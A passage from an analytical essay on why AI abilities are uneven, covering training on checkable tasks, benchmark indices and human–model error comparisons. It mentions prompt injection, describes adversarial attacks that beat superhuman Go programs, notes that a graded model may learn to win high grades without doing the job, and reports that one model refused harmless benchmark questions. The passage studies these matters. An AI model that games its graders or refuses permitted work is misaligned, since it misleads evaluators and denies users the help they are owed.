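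Two years later, the forecast looks accurate for mathematics and software. It looks less accurate for running, which is a very old skill, because robots have overtaken people on flat ground. One defence is that people were never good runners. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* remarks that running seems easy until you see a cheetah do it. That defence is fair, but the theory is useful for forecasting only if someone can say, before seeing how robots perform, which human skills natural selection has refined.

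#### Is there a paradox at all?

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for computers, and plot the results. The essay gives examples for all four combinations:

| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for computers | Judging how bright a picture is; noughts and crosses | Searching the web |
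| Hard for computers | Playing football | Predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers seldom discuss judging brightness, because it is too easy, or reading undeciphered scripts, because almost no one makes progress on it. They concentrate on tasks where people and computers differ, such as playing football and searching the web. Anyone who looks only at those tasks will find that what is hard for people is easy for computers, even if tasks in general show no such relationship.

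The essay also casts doubt on the idea that reasoning is a separate, recent skill. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which could plan how to stack blocks. These programs worked in closed worlds with complete rules but failed in open ones, where reasoning depends on common sense. Computer vision, once a standard example of a hard problem, improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s.

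These are good reasons not to treat the paradox as a general law. They weaken Erdil's version less, because he claims only that a few old and vital skills should take longer than the rest, and he already concedes that a skill's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. But he calls his account speculative, and it is hard to measure how strongly natural selection has acted on a skill.

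AI as Normal Technology suggests another explanation for the limits of AI reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and immediately check which are good. If that is the cause, how long ago a skill evolved hardly matters. The essay, published in January 2026, described AI reasoning in scientific research as largely unsolved. AI systems have since settled famous open problems in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. This fits the explanation better than it fits the essay's pessimism.

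### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Training on verifiable rewards works roughly like this:

1. The model makes many attempts at a problem.
2. A program checks each attempt, for instance by comparing the answer with the known one or by running the code.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of steps that led to success.
4. The process repeats with new problems.

In his November 2025 post *Verifiability*, which Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy set out what a task needs for this kind of practice. A system must be able to start again after a failed attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward. He said the jagged frontier comes from some tasks meeting these conditions better than others. AI improves quickly at mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle with a right answer, but more slowly at creative and strategic work and at tasks that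 combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense. For the slower tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills learned elsewhere carry over.

Companies then spent more where the method worked. In his December 2025 review, quoted in hsu.cy, Karpathy wrote that this training gave so much capability for its cost that it took up computing power originally meant for next-word training. Most of 2025's progress came from longer runs of this training. The initial difference between tasks grew because those with checkable answers also got more of the budget.

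Even when answers can be checked, a model can learn from practice only if it sometimes finds a correct one. Solutions to a large class of problems, called NP-complete, are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, can take impractically long to find. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will get about ten rewards from 1,000 attempts, but one that succeeds once in a million will probably get none and learn nothing.

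Language models do not always need an automatic check to learn a skill. They learned to write fluent essays and hold good conversations largely from human text and human ratings. Developers can also use one model to grade another's work against a list of criteria. These grades are less reliable than the result of running a program, and a model may learn to get high grades without doing the job well, but they let models practice many tasks that have no answer key. More kinds of work therefore become checkable as people build better checks.

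### What companies choose to train on

Some unevenness comes from training decisions that have nothing to do with how hard a task is. According to a summary of his 2026 talk, Karpathy described jaggedness as having two axes: how easily a task can be checked and how much attention it got in training. A model may do badly on an easily checked task because nobody thought to include it in training.

Karpathy's example was chess, at which OpenAI's models improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he attributed the improvement to a choice of training data and said users depend on what the laboratories include. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-4's training data included games between fairly strong chess players. Someone who saw only the two models' results might have concluded that a larger network had suddenly learned to plan ahead.

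Gaps of this kind are among the easiest to close, because a company can add the missing data to its next model if it notices the gap and thinks closing it is worth the cost. Outsiders find these gaps especially hard to predict, because companies publish little about what they train on.

### Unwritten knowledge, adversaries and physical work

Toner's talk adds causes that lie mostly in the workplace. A language model can use only the information someone gives it or it can look up. Software is the ideal case, because a program's code is already text and a developer can hand over all of it. The unwritten knowledge of Toner's colleague who manages grants is much harder to hand over. Toner also expects that a system built for Georgetown's arrangements would have to be rebuilt for the next university.

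A new human employee wouldn't know any of this either, but would pick it up over several months. So the gap in context is partly the same as AI's inability to learn on the job. Better note-keeping would help with the written guidance, but less with requests for exceptions, which depend on colleagues trusting the person who asks.

Hostile settings are different because the difficulty comes from people who respond to every improvement. A scientist using AI to analyse data has no opponent, but an agent that reads email or web pages may encounter a prompt injection, an instruction an attacker has hidden in the text to make the agent do something its owner doesn't want. Toner says such attacks are already holding back the use of agents, and that military users face adversaries with far stronger reasons to attack. People fall for tricks too, but they differ from one another, whereas a trick that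 works on one copy of a model will usually work on all of them.

Jobs that sound alike can differ in how easily a machine can do the physical work. Some laboratories can already run themselves, because a machine can mix powders or liquids and measure the result. But Toner's husband is a chemist whose experiments involve building a part, finding out why it doesn't work and building another. On her last visit, a takeaway container was taped to the equipment. A senior colleague could advise him over a video call, so the advice would usually be defined as a "cognitive" task. But the colleague could advise him well only because of some 40 or 50 years of handling equipment.

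She also notes that the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has changed. It used to mean AI that could do everything a person can, but many people now use it for AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks. A company that reached this easier goal would have produced a very uneven system by design.

### The argument from past technologies

The case for expecting AI to stay uneven can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

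1. Machines that partly copied living things were uneven for long periods.
2. They were uneven because of what their makers left out or optimised for a different purpose.
3. AI is a partial copy of the brain in the same sense.
4. The causes of AI's unevenness will persist.
5. Therefore, AI will stay uneven for a long time.

#### Were past machines uneven for long?

The claim that unevenness lasts is well supported for overall profiles of ability. Aircraft have been far ahead of birds in some respects and behind in others for more than a century, and the same has been true of cameras and eyes for even longer. The claim is much weaker for particular gaps, because aircraft overtook swifts in seven years and running robots overtook people in one. The best-known cases may also be unusual, since nobody has assembled a fair sample.

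#### Did the omissions cause it?

Sometimes a copy's strengths and gaps are clearly linked. Solar panels beat leaves partly because their makers left out growth, repair and seeds, which panels therefore cannot do or produce. In other cases the makers wanted the missing ability but lacked the parts. Zephyr's designers would have kept it in the air for ten months if they could, but batteries store much less energy per kilogram than fat. The running robots of 2024 had good parts but still ran badly as whole machines.

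Stated broadly enough, the premise is almost trivial, because two things that differ in materials, goals and history will nearly always differ in their abilities. Only a perfect copy would be sure to have the same profile as the original. The premise supports a forecast only when it links a particular omission to a particular weakness. For example, an AI system that cannot learn on the job will never get to know the grants office.

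#### Is AI the same kind of copy?

The comparison is weakest here. Aircraft designers copied a wing, a finished organ, while designers of neural networks copied something about how brains learn. If Erdil's argument about the genome is right, evolution also produced a learner, with the details filled in by experience. Unlike a wing, a system that learns can acquire abilities that nobody designed into it.

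Language models also learn from a vast record of human behaviour, as if an aircraft could improve by studying millions of recordings of birds in flight. This makes a model's abilities more like a person's where people have written down what they know, and leaves them weaker where people haven't. The analogy with flight therefore overstates the difference between models and people in areas such as writing and conversation, and is more accurate for manual skills and office politics.

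#### Will the causes persist?

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting which limits of AI will last. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who studied which jobs computers could take over, assumed that programmers would have to plan for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes how new methods overturned that assumption. It also describes how a later forecast, based on what AI could do at the time, failed in the same way when generative AI arrived.

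The causes of unevenness also have very different prospects. The last column of the table is a judgement.

| Cause | What would remove it | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic check of success | Better graders, simulations and records of long-term results | Shrinking, but slowly where results take years |
| Data left out of training | Adding the data | Quick to fix once a company notices and cares |
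| No learning on the job | A method for continual learning | Uncertain, and one advance could close many gaps |
| Adversaries | Defences that hold up against new attacks | Likely to last, because attackers adapt |
| No hands or physical experience | Capable robots and a great deal of practice | Running is largely solved on prepared ground; skilled repair is further off |
| Chips are much faster than neurons at sequences of steps | Nothing that anyone wants | Permanent, and in AI's favour |

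Continual learning matters most for this premise. According to Second Thoughts, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 that AGI would arrive when AI systems could learn continuously. If continual learning is as important as he suggests, several weaknesses that look separate may have one cause and could disappear together. Aviation offers no good parallel, because no single invention would let an airliner perch, heal itself and stay in the air for ten months.

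### A system that learns can fill its own gaps

The most direct objection to the argument is that a good enough general learner would learn whatever it was missing, as people often do. No one evolved to drive or read music, but most people can learn to do either.

Today's networks seem to be weaker learners in this sense. In The Yale Review, Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". She also describes a test by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 190 regardless of their size. Every model the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered problems.

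That evidence covers only the models of 2025, so it doesn't settle what networks can ever do. A better answer to the objection is that general learning doesn't make people equally good at everything. People learn all their lives, but nobody learns to multiply ten-digit numbers as fast as a calculator, because neurons are slow. So people use calculators. AI systems can use tools too, so they may compensate for some of their weaknesses without ever overcoming them.

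A learner also needs experience with the tasks it does badly. Even an AI system with excellent learning methods would have to spend time in the grants office, and someone would have to let it make mistakes there.

### AI researchers that work on AI's weaknesses

Toner gives three examples of the view that jaggedness will disappear. The first is the hope that AI will do AI research and fix its own weaknesses. The second is a "drop-in remote worker" that could take over any job done from home. The third is a chart by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a clever secondary-school pupil, then continues the line up to an automated AI researcher. Because the chart uses a single line, it can't show a system performing much better at some tasks than at others.

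Automated research is well suited to fixing weaknesses that are easy to measure. If an agent keeps misclicking, a research system can generate millions of practice screens, count the errors and try thousands of remedies. Business strategy is harder to improve this way because the system must be able to tell whether a remedy worked, and the difficulty of judging results is what caused the weakness in the first place. Automated research would therefore probably fix the measurable weaknesses first, which could make AI capabilities more uneven for a while.

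Adding more researchers also cannot speed up some work, such as a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Research systems might find methods that need far less data, or predict long-term results from early signs, but nobody can say in advance how much that would help.

Toner argues that if AI progress is uneven, people should push now to use AI for safety research and for defence against biological and computer attacks, so that these uses don't end up among the abilities that lag. If AI were going to improve evenly, she says, it might make sense to wait for better systems.

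### Software changes faster than aircraft

An airliner takes most of a decade to develop and may fly for 30 years. AI companies release important new models several times a year, and a correction can reach every user within days. If a new generation of airliner arrives every 15 years, aviation has had about eight generations since 1903. An AI company that releases a new model generation every six months produces eight in four years.

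This is a good reason not to assume that gaps in AI will last as long as past gaps did. If the number of attempts determines how long a weakness lasts, one that would have lasted a century in aviation might last a few years in software, though that is still a long time for a hospital.

Fast improvement does less to even out a profile, because a company can improve its models' strengths as quickly as their weaknesses. Some of the slower causes of unevenness are also not software problems. Robots wear out and need spare parts, courts take months to decide cases, and earning a supplier's trust takes time.

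### Does biology say anything about engineering?

Yudkowsky's dialogue criticizes forecasts that use the amount of computation in a brain or in evolution to estimate when AI will match people. He argues that brains and machines use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. As an absurd parallel, he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

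He argues that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. He says knowledge usually increases, so estimates of the computing power needed will tend to be too high if they are based on today's methods. He mocks one calculation that evolution used about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain, because engineers don't need to repeat evolution.

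Defenders of Cotra's forecast reply that it used biology mainly to set a loose upper limit on how long human-level AI would take. If one expensive route to human-level AI becomes affordable by a certain date, people will probably have found that route or a cheaper one by then. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the forecast's disputed assumptions held up, including that larger models trained with more computation would keep improving, but that its central date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

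Yudkowsky was writing about dates, but his argument also bears on uneven abilities. If evolution's path is weak evidence about the path engineers take, then a century of uneven aircraft is weak evidence about how long any particular weakness in AI will last. But because the two paths differ, anyone who accepts his argument should be more confident that AI's strengths and weaknesses will differ from those of humans.

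### Uneven and still ahead everywhere

Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that AI will stay worse than people at anything. Suppose an AI system starts three units below people at its weakest task and four units above them at its strongest, and improves by one unit a year at everything. After three years it matches people at its weakest task, and from then on it is ahead at everything, although its strongest and weakest tasks are still seven units apart.

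Toner compares the years before that point to hot fluid rising while cold fluid sinks. The temperatures eventually even out, but for a long time the mixture is full of hot and cold swirls. Unlike the fluid, though, AI need not even out at all. Chips will remain millions of times faster than neurons at sequences of simple steps, so a system that surpassed people at everything would probably still surpass them by a much wider margin at arithmetic than at comforting a child.

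A system stays worse than people at a task only if it stops improving at it or improves extremely slowly. Aircraft followed this pattern with perching because no customer wanted it. AI companies have fewer reasons to leave a weakness unfixed, but they still have to choose where to spend money. AI could plausibly remain worse than people at the work of a university grants office, because success there is hard to check, the knowledge is in people's heads, and a solution for one university would be worth little to another.

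## People and AI systems on the same tests

Researchers can look for AI's remaining weaknesses by giving people and AI systems the same tasks. Morris and colleagues used z-scores to compare Gemini models with people. They also propose summarizing a whole capability profile in one number, which they call the jaggedness index, or *J*.

### The jaggedness index

The calculation has three steps:

1. Calculate the model's z-score for each task. On the mathematics contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 and human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z-score is (13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99.
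2. Choose a limit *C*, such as 3, and clip the z-scores. Anything above 3 counts as 3, and anything below −3 counts as −3.
3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

*J* = √(Σ(*z* − average *z*)² ÷ number of tasks)

Clipping stops one enormous lead from dominating the result. It also avoids infinite values on tasks that no person can do.

For two tasks, *J* is half the distance between a model's two z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, so its *J* is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, which gives a *J* of 0.91. A *J* of zero means a model is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind them, on every task.

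Morris and colleagues interpret the drop from 1.50 to 0.91 as Gemini becoming smoother, in what they call a simplified scenario. Two tasks cannot establish a trend, and with these two, *J* would have fallen in almost any case. The contest has 15 questions, so a perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.50. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 and had almost no room left to improve on the contest, but it still had plenty on the puzzles. Any model that gets full marks on both tests has a *J* of 0.47, however good at mathematics it is.

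The index also depends heavily on the limit, *C*. For example, the limit would matter if we added a third task to Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile, such as multiplying long numbers, on which it scores 8 standard deviations above the human average. Morris and colleagues suggest setting *C* at a meaningful human level, such as the 99th percentile (2.3 standard deviations above average) or the 99.9th (3.1).

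| Limit *C* | *J* with two tasks | *J* with the third task added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| No clipping | 1.50 | 3.75 |

The same superhuman ability therefore leaves *J* unchanged, raises it slightly or more than doubles it. Clipping also hides any unevenness above the limit. With *C* at 3, a future system that was 4 standard deviations ahead of people at its worst task and 400 ahead at its best would have a *J* of zero. This makes *J* a poor guide to whether AI will stay uneven after it has overtaken people.

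Changing the human baseline has a similar effect. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were compared with average adults instead of experts, its z-score in mathematics would almost certainly exceed 3, which would raise its *J* to 2.01 with *C* at 3.

The index also depends on which tasks are chosen. Morris and colleagues discuss lists of cognitive abilities, practical skills and the jobs people use AI for. Psychologists' lists have ten to twenty broad abilities, while one European list of work skills has about 14,000 entries. A model that does well at writing and poorly at vision would look more even on a list with many kinds of writing and one kind of vision than on a list with one of each. The full profile is more useful than the index because it shows which tasks were tested and where the model falls short.

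### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities to test from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below that, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

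The team chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so 100 points, or 100%, means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
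| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a name learned yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy text quickly | 3 | 3 |
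| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Most of the 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. GPT-5 still scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck. In the detailed scores, it also got zero for avoiding invented facts, for visual reasoning, and for working out an unstated rule from feedback on its guesses.

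Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a strength can hide a weakness. A developer can paste an entire codebase into a model's prompt to make up for the model's inability to remember it from the day before. A search engine can supply facts that the model cannot recall reliably. The team calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they will not be enough for jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience. That may be right, but a workaround that covers most jobs also makes the weakness less important, as flash did for cameras' poor performance in dim light.

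#### Objections to the score

An average lets a model make up for having no memory by being good at mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the whole profile, since a system with 90% and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total based on a family of averages:

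average of order *p* = (mean of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s* is the score for each ability. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, and at −1 the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can bring close to zero. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (a point above the original total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

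The stricter total depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's total would have been about 36% rather than 24%, and nobody can measure memory precisely enough to tell 1% from one millionth. Fourati is right that an average can conceal a missing ability, but the 24% is no more reliable than the 57%.

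A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, a standard that many people with university degrees would not meet. The totals therefore do not show that a typical graduate would beat GPT-5 by 43 points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition of AGI does not state whether a system must act on its own initiative or only answer prompts.

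The equal weights are debatable too. Speed counts for as much as mathematics, and GPT-5 lost points for reacting slowly to sounds and pictures, a weakness that would matter in driving but hardly in writing novels. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They deliberately left out physical skills, and all their examples are in English.

The models of 2026 have no official scores. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can apply the tests to a newer model, because the definition is a list of tasks for people to grade, but different graders may reach different totals. Newer models have clearly improved at seeing, as measured by tests with easy questions about pictures.

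### Easy questions in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of questions that most people can answer without special knowledge and that at least one leading model of spring 2026 got wrong. For example, test-takers have to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The Google team had four people try each original question and kept it only if at least three succeeded. The final benchmark has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four similar questions.

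Kelly and colleagues gave the questions to 18 models, six times each. They calculated how often a model was right on a single attempt, and how likely it was to be right on all 16 attempts if it tried each of the four questions in a group four times. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 attempts | All 16, mathematics and symbols | All 16, vision |
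|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

Opus 5.5 trails Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts, but by 29.4 points on the stricter measure, which covers 16 attempts. Part of that difference arises because Opus 5.5 refused to answer some harmless questions, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

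People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final benchmark. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on single attempts across the whole benchmark, even though the team had removed questions that people often got wrong and looked for ones that models got wrong, both of which favoured people. The best models are therefore no longer worse than people at these questions overall, though they may still be worse at some kinds.

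It is harder to say whether people are more consistent, because nobody asked them to answer 16 times. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of being right each time would get all 16 right about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since someone who can count mugs in one picture can usually count them in the next. A model's 92.4% shows that it sometimes fails, but without comparable human results, we can't tell whether it fails more often than a person would.

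People and models also found different questions hard. Before the team removed the questions that people often missed, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and symbols (76%). On the final questions, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and symbols. Across 19 narrower categories, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64). The correlation might be weaker among everyday questions, because the team chose the test questions to expose models' mistakes.

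About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Many were near misses, such as a count off by one. Longer reasoning does not necessarily correct a misreading, and it helped much less with pictures than with symbols. Reducing the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low lowered its 16-attempt score by 42.4 points on mathematics and symbols but by only 3.1 points on vision.

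### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two observers can get the same share of pictures right and still see very differently. To find out, researchers compare their answers picture by picture. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) traces this approach back to the psychology of the 1960s. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed using it to compare people with machines, through a measure called error consistency:

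κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers count as agreeing on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a model each identify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 68 pictures, because both would be right on 64 and both wrong on 4. At the same accuracy, they agree on all 100 if they miss the same 20 pictures (κ = 1), on 80 if they share 10 mistakes (κ ≈ 0.38), and on 60 if they share none (κ = −0.25).

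*LAION-C* (2025) reported agreement values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and various vision models on a set of distorted pictures. To interpret these values, we need to know how closely people agree with each other.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compares people and AI models using existing data on 65 kinds and levels of distortion, such as blurring or reduced contrast. It ranks the distortions by how much each hurt human accuracy, because a distortion that barely affects people might ruin a model's performance, or the reverse. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did not do significantly better than guessing. In the hardest conditions, people also hardly agreed with one another, so a model's failure to make human-like mistakes there is weak evidence about the model.

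On clear pictures, the models were usually more accurate than people. On moderately distorted ones, people's mistakes were more like other people's than like the models'. Models trained on both pictures and text came closest to the human pattern, but Xu and colleagues found that none approached the level of agreement between people.

On one narrow task, some newer models are at least as consistent with people as people are with each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 filled silhouettes of objects, for which ten people's answers were already public. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these reached the human level of consistency, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level, so most of them shared much of the human pattern but not all of it. The estimates for individual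 models are rough because the test had only 80 pictures.

Accuracy only weakly predicted which models made human-like mistakes. For example, CLIP and SigLIP both learned from pictures paired with text. CLIP was about as accurate as people and had nearly the same pattern of errors. SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its pattern of errors was little like theirs.

Athreya and Malladi also gave the models three other tasks, including picking the odd one out among colours and among objects. The models' rankings on different tasks were loosely related, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. A model that groups colours as people do may therefore group objects quite differently from people.

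An AI system can also score well on a test by using a bad method. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a 2018 network that accurately classified pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions beside one. The network could score well on similar pictures but fail in a clinic that used rulers differently.

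An AI system that makes different mistakes from people can be useful alongside them. If a doctor and a program each miss 10% of tumours and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%, but the program adds nothing if it misses the same tumours as the doctor. However, people can find unfamiliar mistakes harder to anticipate.

### How superhuman Go programs lost

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Programs have played far better than the best people since the late 2010s. Measuring the strongest programs by their results against people would have shown an enormous lead and no sign of a weakness.

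*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how a team found a weakness in KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, by training an adversary program purely to beat it. The adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo playing at a superhuman level. Its strategy, which was poor by ordinary standards, was to let KataGo form a ring around some of the adversary's stones and then surround the ring from outside. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it.

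The team's Go expert learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that people can understand and copy the attack, and can easily teach a novice to defend against it. The programs therefore had a real weakness in a skill at which they were superhuman overall. But these studies report only one expert winning unaided, so they do not show that any weak player could do it.

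#### Three attempts to fix the weakness

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for Go AIs, and new adversaries defeated all of them. Such a flaw should be relatively easy to fix in Go, because the rules don't change, an opponent has few options each turn and the attack was already known.

KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and a later version won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman level at 64 positions per move. Another adversary used a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not legally recapture.

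For nine rounds, the team alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had practised against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move.

KataGo normally uses a network designed for images, which detects local patterns. The team trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board more directly, but this program lost to the same kind of attack.

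Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is that the programs learn by playing against themselves. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, so neither copy learns to correct it. This explanation fits the results, but the team reached it mainly by ruling out the type of network as the cause, and did not test it directly.

These experiments cover Go programs only up to May 2024, so they cannot show whether today's versions have the same flaw. But language models of late 2026 still share some weaknesses. In one group of four spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong and made few mistakes on the other three. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that the question's writer had changed.

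A few blind spots barely affect an average score. They matter much more when someone is looking for them, because an attacker who finds a question the system gets wrong can ask it as often as they like.

### Choosing the people and the conditions

Most of these comparisons would give different results with different people. Ten observers supplied the human answers for the silhouettes, and four people tried each question in *Humanity's First Exam*. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, propose testing ten mental faculties with larger and more representative groups. Their procedure, which *On Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) quotes, has three stages:

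1. Test AI systems on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that were not in their training data.
2. Give the same tasks to adults who are representative of the population.
3. Find where each system falls within the range of human results.

The last stage is more informative than comparing two averages. A system at the 60th percentile is better than most people but worse than four in ten. An employer wouldn't hire a translator at the 60th percentile of all adults, so Burnell and colleagues would need a separate expert baseline to answer questions about jobs.

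Effort also affects scores. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people typically spent one or two minutes on a question, while the models in the table ran at their highest reasoning settings. Three of four people added or missed a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence. They would probably have checked more carefully if a mistake had cost them money. GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse at a low reasoning setting, where its accuracy on single attempts fell from 97.8% to 94.9% and its score for 16 attempts fell from 92.4% to 74.3%.

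The people also had pen and paper but no calculator, and the models could not search the web or run code. This is a fair way to compare unaided abilities but a poor guide to office work, because a person with a word processor can count letters perfectly, and so can a model that writes a one-line program. Tools would help less with the mugs, since the model would still have to see the steam.

If a model was trained on the questions, its score may reflect memory instead of skill. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The simplest protection is to keep questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and withheld the other 432. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or writing similar ones, which also tests whether a model can handle small changes.

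Tests designed for people can mislead even when the questions are new. Mitchell points out that the designers of such tests assume the test-taker has not memorised much of the internet. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably also read a contract, follow a conversation with a client and remember it the next day, because people who can do one of these things can usually do the others. A model passing the exam is much weaker evidence that it has those abilities, so an employer would have to test them separately.

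## Benchmark records: whether abilities rise together and weak spots fill

Hundreds of AI models have now been tested on many of the same benchmarks, so researchers can check whether models' abilities are correlated, as people's tend to be. If they are, a model that beats its predecessor at mathematics should usually beat it at most other things too. The results also show how quickly particular weaknesses have disappeared.

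### What factor analysis measures

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones. He proposed that the cause was a single general intelligence, *g*. One factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

To find such a factor, a researcher makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each test. The simplest method, principal component analysis, then works like this:

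1. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from person to person. This is the first factor.
3. Find another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first factor, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and repeat.

The first factor's share of the variance shows how well one number per person could replace the whole table. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, then:

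share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

Twelve uncorrelated tests give a share of 8%, while twelve tests with correlations of 0.79 give 81%. Some versions of factor analysis first remove the variation specific to each test, so their percentages are not exactly comparable.

Several explanations can account for the same correlations, so we cannot infer the cause from a large share. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson, a later psychologist, argued that every test draws on many small abilities and that any two tests share some of them. Others think abilities help one another develop.

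### One factor in the scores of AI models

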